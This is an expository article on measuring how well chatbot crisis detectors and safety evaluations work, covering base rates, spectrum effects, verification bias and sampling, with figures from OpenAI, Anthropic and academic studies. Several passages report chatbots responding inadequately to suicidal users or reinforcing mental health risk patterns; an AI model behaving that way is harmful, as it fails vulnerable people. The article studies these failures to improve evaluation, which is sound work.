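Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the odds formula around to find how good a tool must be for a given share of its flags to be correct. His subject is the software that US courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to be violent if released before trial. The rule is general:

likelihood ratio needed = [target ÷ (1 − target)] × [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence]

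If 3% of defendants are later arrested for a violent felony, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its "high risk" labels to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6. Crisis detectors can achieve much higher ratios, but crises are much rarer than these arrests. The next table gives the requirements at a prevalence of 0.05% for a detector that catches 99% of crises.

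| Share of flags that are correct | Likelihood ratio needed | Specificity needed | False alarms per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 222 | 99.55% | 4,455 |
| 25% | 666 | 99.85% | 1,485 |
| 50% | 1,999 | 99.95% | 495 |
| 75% | 5,997 | 99.98% | 165 |
| 90% | 17,991 | 99.994% | 55 |

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector can wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 2,000. As a rule of thumb, most alarms are false whenever the false positive rate is higher than the prevalence. OpenAI makes a similar point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. By the same rule, the test would need a specificity of about 99.99% to avoid that.

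Higher sensitivity hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. If the Verily filter caught every crisis, that share would rise only from 5.8% to 5.9%. Halving its false positive rate would raise the share to 11%.

Recalibration doesn't lower the share of alarms that are false either. Developers often rescale a model's scores to match observed frequencies, so a score of 0.9 might become a "6% chance of a crisis". Pollanen proves that if the rescaling keeps messages in the same order, the likelihood ratio at each matching threshold stays the same. The operator could raise the threshold to flag only the highest-scoring messages, but the detector would then usually miss more crises.

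### Why 900 harmless messages are too few

Testing a detector on 900 harmless messages is too few to establish a specificity of 99.95%. A detector that good would raise 0.45 false alarms on average, so it would often raise none. But a detector with four times the false positive rate, 0.2%, would have about a one in six chance of raising none. At 0.05% prevalence, only 20% of that detector's flags would be correct.

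By the "rule of three", if a detector makes no errors on n independent messages, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because a detector with that error rate would get a perfect score only about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 900 harmless messages therefore shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 0.33%. At a rate of 0.33%, 13% of flags would be correct. To show that at least half of flags are correct, the detector would need a perfect score on about 6,000 harmless messages. If it raised one false alarm, the test would need about 9,600 harmless messages.

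At 0.05% prevalence, the confidence interval for the Verily filter's specificity implies that between 3% and 11% of its flags would be correct. For OpenAI's filter, the range is from 3% to at least 30%, so the test doesn't show which filter's flags are more reliable.

An operator can measure specificity on its own traffic without labeling every message. It could run the detector on 100,000 messages and have clinicians read only the flagged ones, perhaps 850. Because almost all the messages are harmless, dividing the number of false alarms by 100,000 gives nearly the right false positive rate.

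### False alarms over a whole conversation

Even when the false positive rate per message is low, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the conversation. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance of getting through 50 harmless messages without a false alarm is 0.992^50, or 67%, so about 33% of such conversations would contain at least one. At the 14.1% rate from Aegis, 78% of conversations would contain one within ten harmless messages.

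This calculation again assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but the same users probably trigger it repeatedly. A detector that rechecks earlier messages can also flag the same misleading phrase more than once.

Clustering can greatly change how many conversations contain a false alarm. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 40% of messages in 2% of harmless conversations and none in the rest. Its average false positive rate is still 0.8%, but only 2% of 50-message conversations contain a false alarm. If the same number of false alarms were spread so that no conversation had more than one, 40% of conversations would contain one.

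*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector made by the digital health company Sword Health. One model reads each new message along with the earlier conversation, and a second model checks anything the first one flags. On 400 simulated conversations, which psychologists labelled for risk of self-harm or harm to others, the detector's specificity was 96% per turn but only 85% per conversation.

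That is a smaller drop than independent errors would cause. The simulated conversations averaged 14 turns. If half of those were the user's, a 4% false positive rate would have led to a false alarm in about 25% of safe conversations, and if all 14 were, in about 44%. The actual figure was 15%, which fits with errors that cluster. (The comparison is rough, because the figure per turn may include safe turns from conversations that became risky later.)

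Checking every turn also gives the detector more chances to catch a crisis. Its sensitivity was 57% per turn and 92% per conversation. The gap arose partly because the detector and the psychologists often disagreed about exactly when the risk appeared.

Even when flags are counted by conversation, most can be false because crises are rare. About two thirds of the simulated conversations were risky, and 92% of the detector's flags were correct. On a service like the mental health app Ash, where about 1% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, only about 6% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

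The share of flags that are correct also depends on how the conversations are labeled. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist thought it was. When they required a majority instead, the share of harm-to-others flags that were correct fell from 84% to 55%.

### Testing the prediction on financial data

The formula for predictive value is right if its inputs are right. A projection from a test set can still be wrong, because the detector's sensitivity or false positive rate may be different in real use than on the test set. Projections are usually hard to check, because nobody knows which flags are false.

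Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found an exception in finance. Their detector treated sudden moves in the price of S&P 500 futures as signs of a major US economic announcement. The researchers could check every detection against official records of when the announcements happened. They ran the detector on three sets of dates that differed greatly in how common announcements were.

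| Dates searched | Number of time windows | Windows with a real announcement | Detections that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

In the third set, 18.3% of the detections were real, close to the 17.7% predicted using Bayes' theorem and far below the 95.5% average from the first two sets.

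This success is narrow because Huang and colleagues used the sensitivity they had measured in the third set itself, so they were mainly testing their false positive rate. They had calculated a rate of 36.1% from the design of the detector, which reacted to about a third of ordinary price movements because of a scaling error. The prediction worked because the actual rate was similar in both sets. Their counts imply about 31% on first Fridays and 35% on the business days.

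A crisis detector's false positive rate may vary from one set of messages to another. The Verily filter's rate was 0.8% on one set and 14.1% on another, even though half the messages in both were crises. A projection from the first set would have badly underestimated the false positives in the second.

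## Does enriching a test set change the false negative rate?

Enriching a test set does not change the false negative rate if the added crisis conversations are like the ones already in it. If they are easier or harder to recognise, the rate changes, sometimes severalfold. Developers rarely enrich a test set without also changing how hard its crises are to recognise, because the crisis conversations they can write, collect or simulate are seldom a random sample of those their users have.

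### Adding more crises of the same kind

Suppose a test set contains D crises, of which the detector misses M, and N harmless conversations, of which it wrongly flags F. A developer then multiplies the number of crises by k without changing what they are like. On average:

false negative rate = kM ÷ kD = M ÷ D

false positive rate = F ÷ N

The k cancels out of the first line and does not appear in the second, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Figures that combine the two groups do change with k. Precision, for instance, becomes k(D − M) ÷ [k(D − M) + F], which rises towards 100% as k grows.

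The next table uses the invented service from earlier, whose detector catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. The 9,900 harmless conversations stay the same while the number of crises rises from 100 to 1,100 and then to 9,900.

| | 1% crises | 10% crises | 50% crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
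| Positive predictive value (precision) | 15% | 67% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| F1 | 26% | 77% | 92% |
| Missed crises per conversation | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

F1, a popular score in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Here it rises from 26% to 92% with no change to the detector. An F1 from a balanced test set therefore depends heavily on how many crises are in the set.

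The extra crises are still useful because they make the estimate of the false negative rate more precise. Going from 100 crises to 9,900 shrinks the margin of error on a measured rate of 10% from about 6 percentage points to about 0.6. The added crises have to be new, since copies of the original 100 would add no information.

The proof assumes that the detector stays the same, but enrichment may change the detector, and therefore its false negative rate, if the developer uses the test set to choose the threshold. On a balanced set, the most accurate threshold will be fairly low, since there are many crises to miss. On a set with 1% crises, the most accurate threshold will usually be higher, so the detector will miss a larger share of them.

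The proof also assumes that the reference labels are right. If clinicians recognised every crisis but mislabelled one harmless message in 1,000 as a crisis, they would make about one mistake in a balanced set of 2,000 messages, but about 1,000 in a million real messages containing 500 crises. A detector that missed 50 of the real crises and correctly did not flag 950 of the mislabelled messages would appear to miss 1,000 crises out of 1,500, a false negative rate of 67% instead of 10%. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because the detector is more likely to flag harmless messages that clinicians mislabel than other harmless messages.

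### Changing the kind of crisis

Some crises are easier to detect than others, and the overall false negative rate is a weighted average over the different kinds:

false negative rate = (share of crises of kind 1 × miss rate for kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × miss rate for kind 2) + …

The shares add up to 100%. Take a detector that misses 1% of explicit messages, such as "I want to kill myself", and 30% of ambiguous ones. (Both rates are invented.)

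| Explicit / ambiguous crises | False negative rate | Missed out of 500 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 91% / 9% | 3.6% | about 18 |
| 50% / 50% | 15.5% | about 78 |
| 10% / 90% | 27.1% | about 136 |

The first row is the mix that Nelson and colleagues used in their Verily test set. It is hard to say which row is closest to ChatGPT's traffic, because OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal ideation or intent counts explicit and implicit signs together.

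If the miss rates for each kind of crisis are right, the overall miss rate must lie between the two, 1% and 30%. This detector would meet an operator's target of missing fewer than 5% of crises only if fewer than about 14% of them were ambiguous.

The formula can't account for kinds of crisis that the test set leaves out, such as those expressed in the private code of shapes and colours that one Ash user devised. Suppose 5% of real crises are of such kinds, the detector misses all of them, and the rest follow the 91/9 mix. The test would give a false negative rate of 3.6%, but the true rate would be 8.4%.

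### Four ways to get the mix wrong

The false positive rate is also a weighted average, taken over kinds of harmless conversation. Suppose the same detector wrongly flags 0.1% of everyday conversations and 20% of harmless ones that look alarming, such as a crime novel or a nurse's question about overdoses. If half the crises in real traffic are ambiguous and 1% of the harmless conversations look alarming, the true false negative rate is 15.5% and the true false positive rate is 0.3%. A developer could overestimate or underestimate either rate.

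| Test set contains | Rate affected | Measured | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many explicit crises (91%) | False negative rate | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| Too many ambiguous crises (90%) | False negative rate | 27.1% | 15.5% |
| Only everyday harmless conversations | False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Too many alarming harmless conversations (50%) | False positive rate | 10% | 0.3% |

A test set that pairs explicit crises with everyday chat makes a detector look good on both false negatives and false positives. It is also the easiest kind to build, because both groups are simple to write and label. A developer who worries about overconfidence may instead fill both groups with difficult cases, which makes the detector look worse than it is.

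The share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the detector's errors on harmless conversations. If 0.05% of conversations were crises, about 12% of this detector's flags would be correct. The projected share would be 30% using the set with only everyday conversations and 0.4% using the set where half look alarming, even if both sets gave the right false negative rate.

### What medical researchers found

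Medical researchers call this dependence on the kind of case the spectrum effect. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) warned that a test can look better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease if the study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They gave two examples of tests that raised high hopes and then disappointed: the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

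Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the cause of this effect in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases, such as high blood pressure, are a matter of degree, and a doctor draws a line somewhere on the scale. Every measurement has some error, so a test mostly misclassifies people who are close to the line, and the number of mistakes depends on how many people are close to it.

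Their simulations show that this can happen at a fixed prevalence. In two of the simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. In the first, everyone lay on a single bell curve, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two separate clusters, as they might if a researcher recruited patients from a hospital and controls from the community, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. The false negative rate was therefore 15% in the first population and 2% in the second.

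Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a hypothetical doctor who reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compares infected patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The second covers the general population, and gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have an infection, 78% of positive results would be correct based on the first report's figures, but only 50% based on the second's. The doctor adjusts for prevalence in both cases, but this doesn't correct for the unrepresentative patients in the first report.

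Suicide risk is presumably also a matter of degree. Most people who use a general assistant are far from a crisis, so those who are in one may tend to be only slightly past the threshold for one. If so, crises on ChatGPT would be harder to detect than crises on a mental health app, as well as rarer.

Researchers have tried to measure the effect by comparing studies with different designs. They usually express a test's performance as a diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that it flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. For a detector with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%, the ratio is (90 ÷ 10) ÷ (5 ÷ 95), or 171.

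Lijmer, Mol and colleagues examined 184 studies of 218 tests in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (1999). Studies that recruited sick people and a separate control group reported odds ratios three times as high as those from studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the detector's odds ratio of 171 were three times its true value and its false positive rate were correct, its actual false negative rate would be 25%.

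Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 studies from different meta-analyses and got a much less certain answer. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of clinical cohorts, but only five studies did this, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The overestimate was severe for a test for a bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. In the 37 other studies with separately recruited cases and controls, the ratio was 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4), so there was little sign of inflation.

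Rutjes and colleagues think severe cases raise sensitivity because they are easier to detect, and healthy controls raise specificity because they give fewer false positives. That reasoning is convincing, but these results are a poor basis for a correction factor because the size of the effect depends on the test and on how unusual the chosen cases are. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an extreme example, a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants. The meta-analysis found that accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms, presumably also measured by odds ratios.

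Selection can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found that odds ratios were half as high (0.3 to 0.9) in studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test as in studies that chose them by symptoms. They guess that people who are obviously ill or obviously well don't get the test, which leaves the difficult cases. A crisis detector could likewise look worse if its developer tested it on conversations that moderators had found hard to judge.

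In the largest study, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined how accuracy varies with prevalence across 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They excluded studies that recruited cases and controls separately. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. In the highest-prevalence quarter, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

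An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses found the same pattern for specificity but no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Murad and colleagues suggest that the earlier analysis was too small to detect one.

This is consistent with the proof that adding more crises of the same kind doesn't change the false negative rate. A specialist clinic has a larger share of sick patients than a family doctor, and they are usually sicker, so prevalence and sensitivity rise together without one causing the other. Murad and colleagues therefore treat prevalence as a possible stand-in for severity. An operator whose traffic has a far smaller share of crises than the test set should suspect that the crises also differ in kind.

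### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

The best-known test results from chatbot companies come from deliberately difficult conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It estimated that its latest models stayed above 95% on a separate set of long conversations, also chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Two hard test sets from the same developer can therefore differ in difficulty.

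OpenAI published only relative changes for real traffic. It estimated that responses falling short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In a million responses from these conversations, 35,000 would still fall short in the first case and 3,500 in the second.

These relative changes can still be compared with the changes on the tests.

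| Subject | Failures on the hard test, old and new GPT-5 | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% and 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For suicide and self-harm, the improvement after the update was about the same on the test as in estimated traffic. For the other two subjects, it was larger on the test. The failure rate for psychosis and mania fell to 11% of its old level on the test, but to an estimated 35% in traffic.

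Anthropic ran three kinds of test on its models in late 2025. The first used single messages. The second used longer scenarios to check, among other things, whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. In the third, newer models picked up real conversations partway through. Users had shared these conversations through Anthropic's feedback button, and older Claude models had begun to handle many of them badly. It is harder for the newer model to change course in this test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already.

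| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Fall in failures, Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% | 68% |
| Continued real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% | 86% |

Opus 4.5 therefore has a failure rate of 1.4%, 14% or 9%, depending on the test. Part of the difference comes from the cases and part from stricter marking, since a reply to a single message can't fail for neglecting a follow-up question. The test also affects how the models compare. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are level on single messages, but Sonnet fails three times as often in the continued conversations.

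Anthropic ran all three tests without Claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that include guidance on sensitive conversations, so none of the results is an estimate for Claude.ai. Anthropic also says the third test shows whether a newer model can respond well in a conversation that an older model mishandled, not how well it would do in a new one.

### Why 9% of 1.2 million is the wrong sum

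ChatGPT failed in 9% of a set of conversations about suicide that OpenAI picked for their difficulty. Mainly because of that selection, we can't estimate how many suicidal people it fails by multiplying 9% by the 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. That calculation gives 108,000 people a week. Suppose that one in 20 real conversations is as hard as those in the test, and that the model fails in 0.5% of the others. The overall failure rate would then be about 0.9%, and the same calculation would give about 11,000 people a week.

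Those inputs are invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower. It could even exceed 9% if users often get into trouble in ways that OpenAI's test doesn't cover.

The two numbers also measure different things. The 9% is a share of test conversations, while the 1.2 million is a number of people, some of whom have several such conversations in a week. The test covers self-harm and suicide generally, but the 1.2 million includes only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent.

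A response can also fail the test and still offer help. OpenAI grades each response on several conditions, so a reply that includes a helpline number might fail because of one poor sentence. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

### Tests built from an older model's failures

Developers often collect the conversations that an existing model handled badly and test the next model on them. This is a sensible way to check whether they have fixed known problems, but it exaggerates the improvement.

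Chance is one reason the failure rate can change when a test set is built from past failures, because a chatbot can answer the same message well on one attempt and badly on the next. Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 900 have a 5% chance of a bad reply and 100 have a 55% chance. A model will fail on about 100 of them, 45 from the first group and 55 from the second. If the developer keeps those 100 and runs the same model on them again, it will fail on only about 33, so failures will appear to have fallen by two thirds.

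Researchers can remove this illusion by running the old model again on the chosen messages and comparing the new model with that second result. OpenAI's old model scored 77% on the suicide test, so the company didn't count the old failures as a score of zero. Anthropic also gives a score for Opus 4.1 on the continued conversations.

A second run doesn't help if the two models have different weaknesses. Suppose the old model fails on 20% of messages about self-harm hidden in fiction and on none that use slang, while the new model fails on 20% of the slang messages and none of the fictional ones. If the two kinds are equally common, both models fail 10% of the time. A test set made from the old model's failures would contain only fictional messages, so the new model would get a perfect score.

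This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 improved most on conversations that older Claude models had handled, and why two of OpenAI's three tests improved more than its traffic did. Neither company's post has enough detail to tell. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used to judge that a conversation was likely to go wrong, and it may simply have trained the new model on problems that are more common in the test than in traffic.

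### Bad replies and missed flags

OpenAI's 91% and Anthropic's three scores measure what the chatbot wrote, so they are not false negative rates for a crisis detector.

*ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study of a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai found that its suicide-crisis alerts appeared inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm. A specific plan is about as explicit as a crisis gets, so explicit messages were not reliably easy for this product to detect. Measuring the miss rate for each kind of message is safer than guessing which kinds are hard.

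A tool can be better at detecting crises than at detecting bad replies to them. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* describes ASTRA, a language model with detailed instructions that checks whole conversations between a user and an AI therapist for risky behaviour by either. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 100 conversations written by three clinicians. It detected every conversation in which the user indicated thoughts of self-harm (95% confidence interval 84% to 100%), but only 74% of those in which the AI therapist responded inadequately to such thoughts (54% to 90%).

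### What hard and simulated tests can establish

A good reason to use difficult test sets is that easy ones soon stop being informative. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate. On 1,000 ordinary crisis conversations with a 1% failure rate, the old model would fail about ten times and the new one about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 1,000 hard conversations with a 20% failure rate, the old model would fail about 200 times and the new one about 100. If both models face the same conversations under the same conditions, the developer can be confident that the new one is better at those conversations.

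Hard tests also show where a system is weak. VERA-MH, the open-source test that uses language models to play suicidal users, assesses chatbots under five headings, including whether they detect possible risk, ask about it and guide the user to human care. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that, according to the test's AI judge, in half of the 90 simulated conversations the chatbot never properly checked whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. In 12%, it failed to refer the user to a specific 24-hour crisis service. A developer can act on either finding without knowing how often the problem occurs in real conversations.

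Simulations also make it easy to compare products. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes SIM-VAIL, which tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with 30 simulated users. The user profiles combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six aims for the conversation. Concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Because each vulnerability is a separate category, results like these, unlike a single overall score, can be used directly in the case-mix formula.

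The VERA-MH validation study tested whether an AI judge can stand in for clinicians. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the main AI judge scored 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view. This strongly supports using the judge to compare chatbots, but the judge also produces false negatives. Depending on the model, it recognised only 77% to 85% of what clinicians rated as potentially very harmful.

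The same study found that the case mix is hard to control even in a simulation. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to disclose distress, but clinicians who read the conversations gave openness ratings that matched the instructions only 37% of the time. Their ratings of suicide risk matched 72% of the time, and in nearly all the mismatches the risk seemed lower than intended. A developer who asks a language model for 50 ambiguous crises may therefore get a rather different mix of cases.

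All ten authors work for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH. They say they don't yet know whether its results carry over to real conversations, and they want to test it on data with "less enriched" rates of suicide risk. Testing at a lower rate of risk would help show how often the judge raises false concerns. It would not, by itself, show whether the false negative rate holds in real conversations, because that depends on whether the simulated crises resemble real ones.

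In ASTRA's test, the clinicians deliberately made about half of the risky behaviour overt, such as a specific plan for suicide, and half subtle, such as thoughts of not waking up. ASTRA caught every user who indicated self-harm, so its measured false negative rate would be zero for any mix. But the published confidence interval implies only 21 such conversations, so perhaps ten were subtle. A detector that misses a quarter of subtle disclosures would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

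The labels may also have favoured ASTRA a little, because the human raters worked from the same written instructions as the model. The results show that a language model can recognise indirect disclosures written by clinicians, which a simple keyword filter would probably miss. But Szoke and colleagues say the results are not evidence that ASTRA is ready for deployment.

### Reweighting a test result

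If a test gives a miss rate for each kind of crisis, an operator can estimate its overall miss rate by weighting each rate by that kind's share of the crises in its own traffic. Those shares are hard to find because the most obvious source, the crises that the detector has caught, contains too few of the kinds it tends to miss.

The earlier detector misses 1% of explicit crises and 30% of ambiguous ones. On a service with 500 of each, it would catch 495 explicit crises and 350 ambiguous ones, so only 41% of the crises the operator sees would be ambiguous. Using that share in the formula gives a false negative rate of 13.0%, but the true rate is 15.5%.

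The operator can correct this by dividing each count by the detector's sensitivity for that kind. Both 495 ÷ 0.99 and 350 ÷ 0.70 equal 500, and with these corrected counts the formula gives the right answer.

The correction works only if the detector misses the same share of each kind of message in traffic as it did in the test. Suppose real ambiguous messages are vaguer than the ones in the test set, and the detector misses 50% of them instead of 30%. It would catch 250 of the 500 ambiguous messages, and the operator would estimate that there had been only 357. The corrected false negative rate would be 13.1%, but the true rate would be 25.5%. The operator couldn't find the mistake by reviewing flagged conversations, because the 250 missed messages were not flagged.

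## How can missed crises be counted when almost every conversation contains none?

Every crisis that a detector misses is in a conversation it didn't flag. Operators mostly review the conversations it did flag, because there are fewer of them and a larger share contain a crisis. Reviewing those gives the precision (positive predictive value) but not the false negative rate. If clinicians read all 585 flagged conversations in the invented service from earlier, they would find 90 crises, whether the detector had missed ten others or a thousand.

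Microsoft researchers faced this limit in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or discouraging human relationships. The detectors do not detect user crises. On a human-labelled test set, the best detector found an average of 76% of the behaviours. The researchers then ran it on outside collections of unlabelled conversations. In one collection, a human check found that 96.6% of its flags were correct. But nobody had read a representative sample of the replies it didn't flag, so the researchers write that they "cannot estimate recall or population prevalence".

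### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination that shows whether the test was right. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy.

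| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so most of the missed cancers never entered the calculation. The Begg–Greenes correction, named after the two researchers who proposed it, applies the cancer rate in each group's biopsies to the whole group:

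missed cases = all negatives × (cases found among checked negatives ÷ checked negatives)

Applying the same calculation to the positives gives the number of cases caught. In the example, the scan caught about 67 cancers and missed 50, so its sensitivity was 57% and its false negative rate was 43%, not 9%.

The correction works because the share of cancers in each row is a predictive value. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determined who was checked, but not if other information played a part. Suppose the invented service reads an unflagged conversation only when a user complains, and finds five crises in 50 such conversations. Applying that 10% to all 9,415 unflagged conversations would give an estimate of 942 missed crises, when the true number is ten.

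Even with a properly chosen sample, the estimate can depend on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have risen from 77% to 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a real study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered it to 70%. A review will find fewer misses when the detector is better, so each miss affects the result more.

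### What a random sample costs

A random sample of all conversations avoids verification bias, since the detector has no influence on which ones the clinicians read. But if 0.05% of conversations contain a crisis, 10,000 labels will yield about five. (OpenAI's 0.05% is for messages, but it is a convenient figure for rare crises.)

Five crises are too few to estimate the false negative rate precisely. If the detector missed one of them, its measured rate would be 20%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. An exact interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. Here it excludes true rates so low that the detector would miss one or more of five crises less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that it would miss one or none less than 2.5% of the time. The usual "plus or minus" formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for so few cases.

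Measuring the frequency of a rare event to within a fifth of its value takes a sample large enough to contain about 96 events, which is about 96 ÷ p conversations if the frequency is p. If 0.05% of conversations contain a crisis and the detector misses 10% of those, missed crises make up 0.005% of all conversations, so clinicians would need to label about 1.9 million conversations. At two minutes each, that would take 64,000 hours.

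Simulating traffic has the same problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic prompts, also loses resolution when the behaviour is very rare.

### Zero misses out of what?

Suppose the reviewers find no missed crises at all. The rule of three from earlier, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives an upper limit. If an event has probability r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives:

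upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation becomes 4.6 ÷ n for 99% confidence, because 0.01 replaces 0.05.

If clinicians read 1,000 random conversations and find no missed crises, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.3% of conversations, not of crises. If 0.05% of conversations contain a crisis, a detector that never flags anything would miss every crisis but still pass this test about 61% of the time, because the sample would contain no crises.

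A review can set an upper bound on the false negative rate only by examining true crises. The next table shows how many it would need, assuming the detector flagged every one.

| True crises found, all flagged | 95% upper limit on the false negative rate | Random conversations needed at 0.05% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 20,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 60,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 200,000 |
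| 300 | 1.0% | 600,000 |

These are exact limits. For five crises, 3 ÷ n would give 60%, so the shortcut is best kept for samples of more than about 30. In the audit of the mental health app Ash, where an AI judge flagged all six crises in a random sample, Stamatis and colleagues gave an exact interval for its sensitivity of 54.1% to 100%. (Theirs is a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider than the limits in the table.)

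A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly someone looked. When a drug trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how many patients they followed. An operator that learns of missed crises only from complaints could report zero for years.

### Reading more where misses are likely

Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Missed crises are probably more common just below the threshold than far below it, so clinicians can find more of them by reading a larger share of the conversations that score just below it. In this method, called stratified sampling, the operator divides conversations into groups by score, draws a random sample from each, and weights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its true size.

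Suppose a service has a million conversations, and clinicians read 4,500 of them.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Crises found | Weight | Estimated crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Nearly flagged | 40,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Neither | 950,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 317 | 0 |

The weight of each conversation the clinicians read is the number of conversations it represents. The detector caught an estimated 4,000 crises and missed an estimated 400, a false negative rate of 9%. Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 5% (10 out of 210), because the clinicians read a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the nearly flagged ones.

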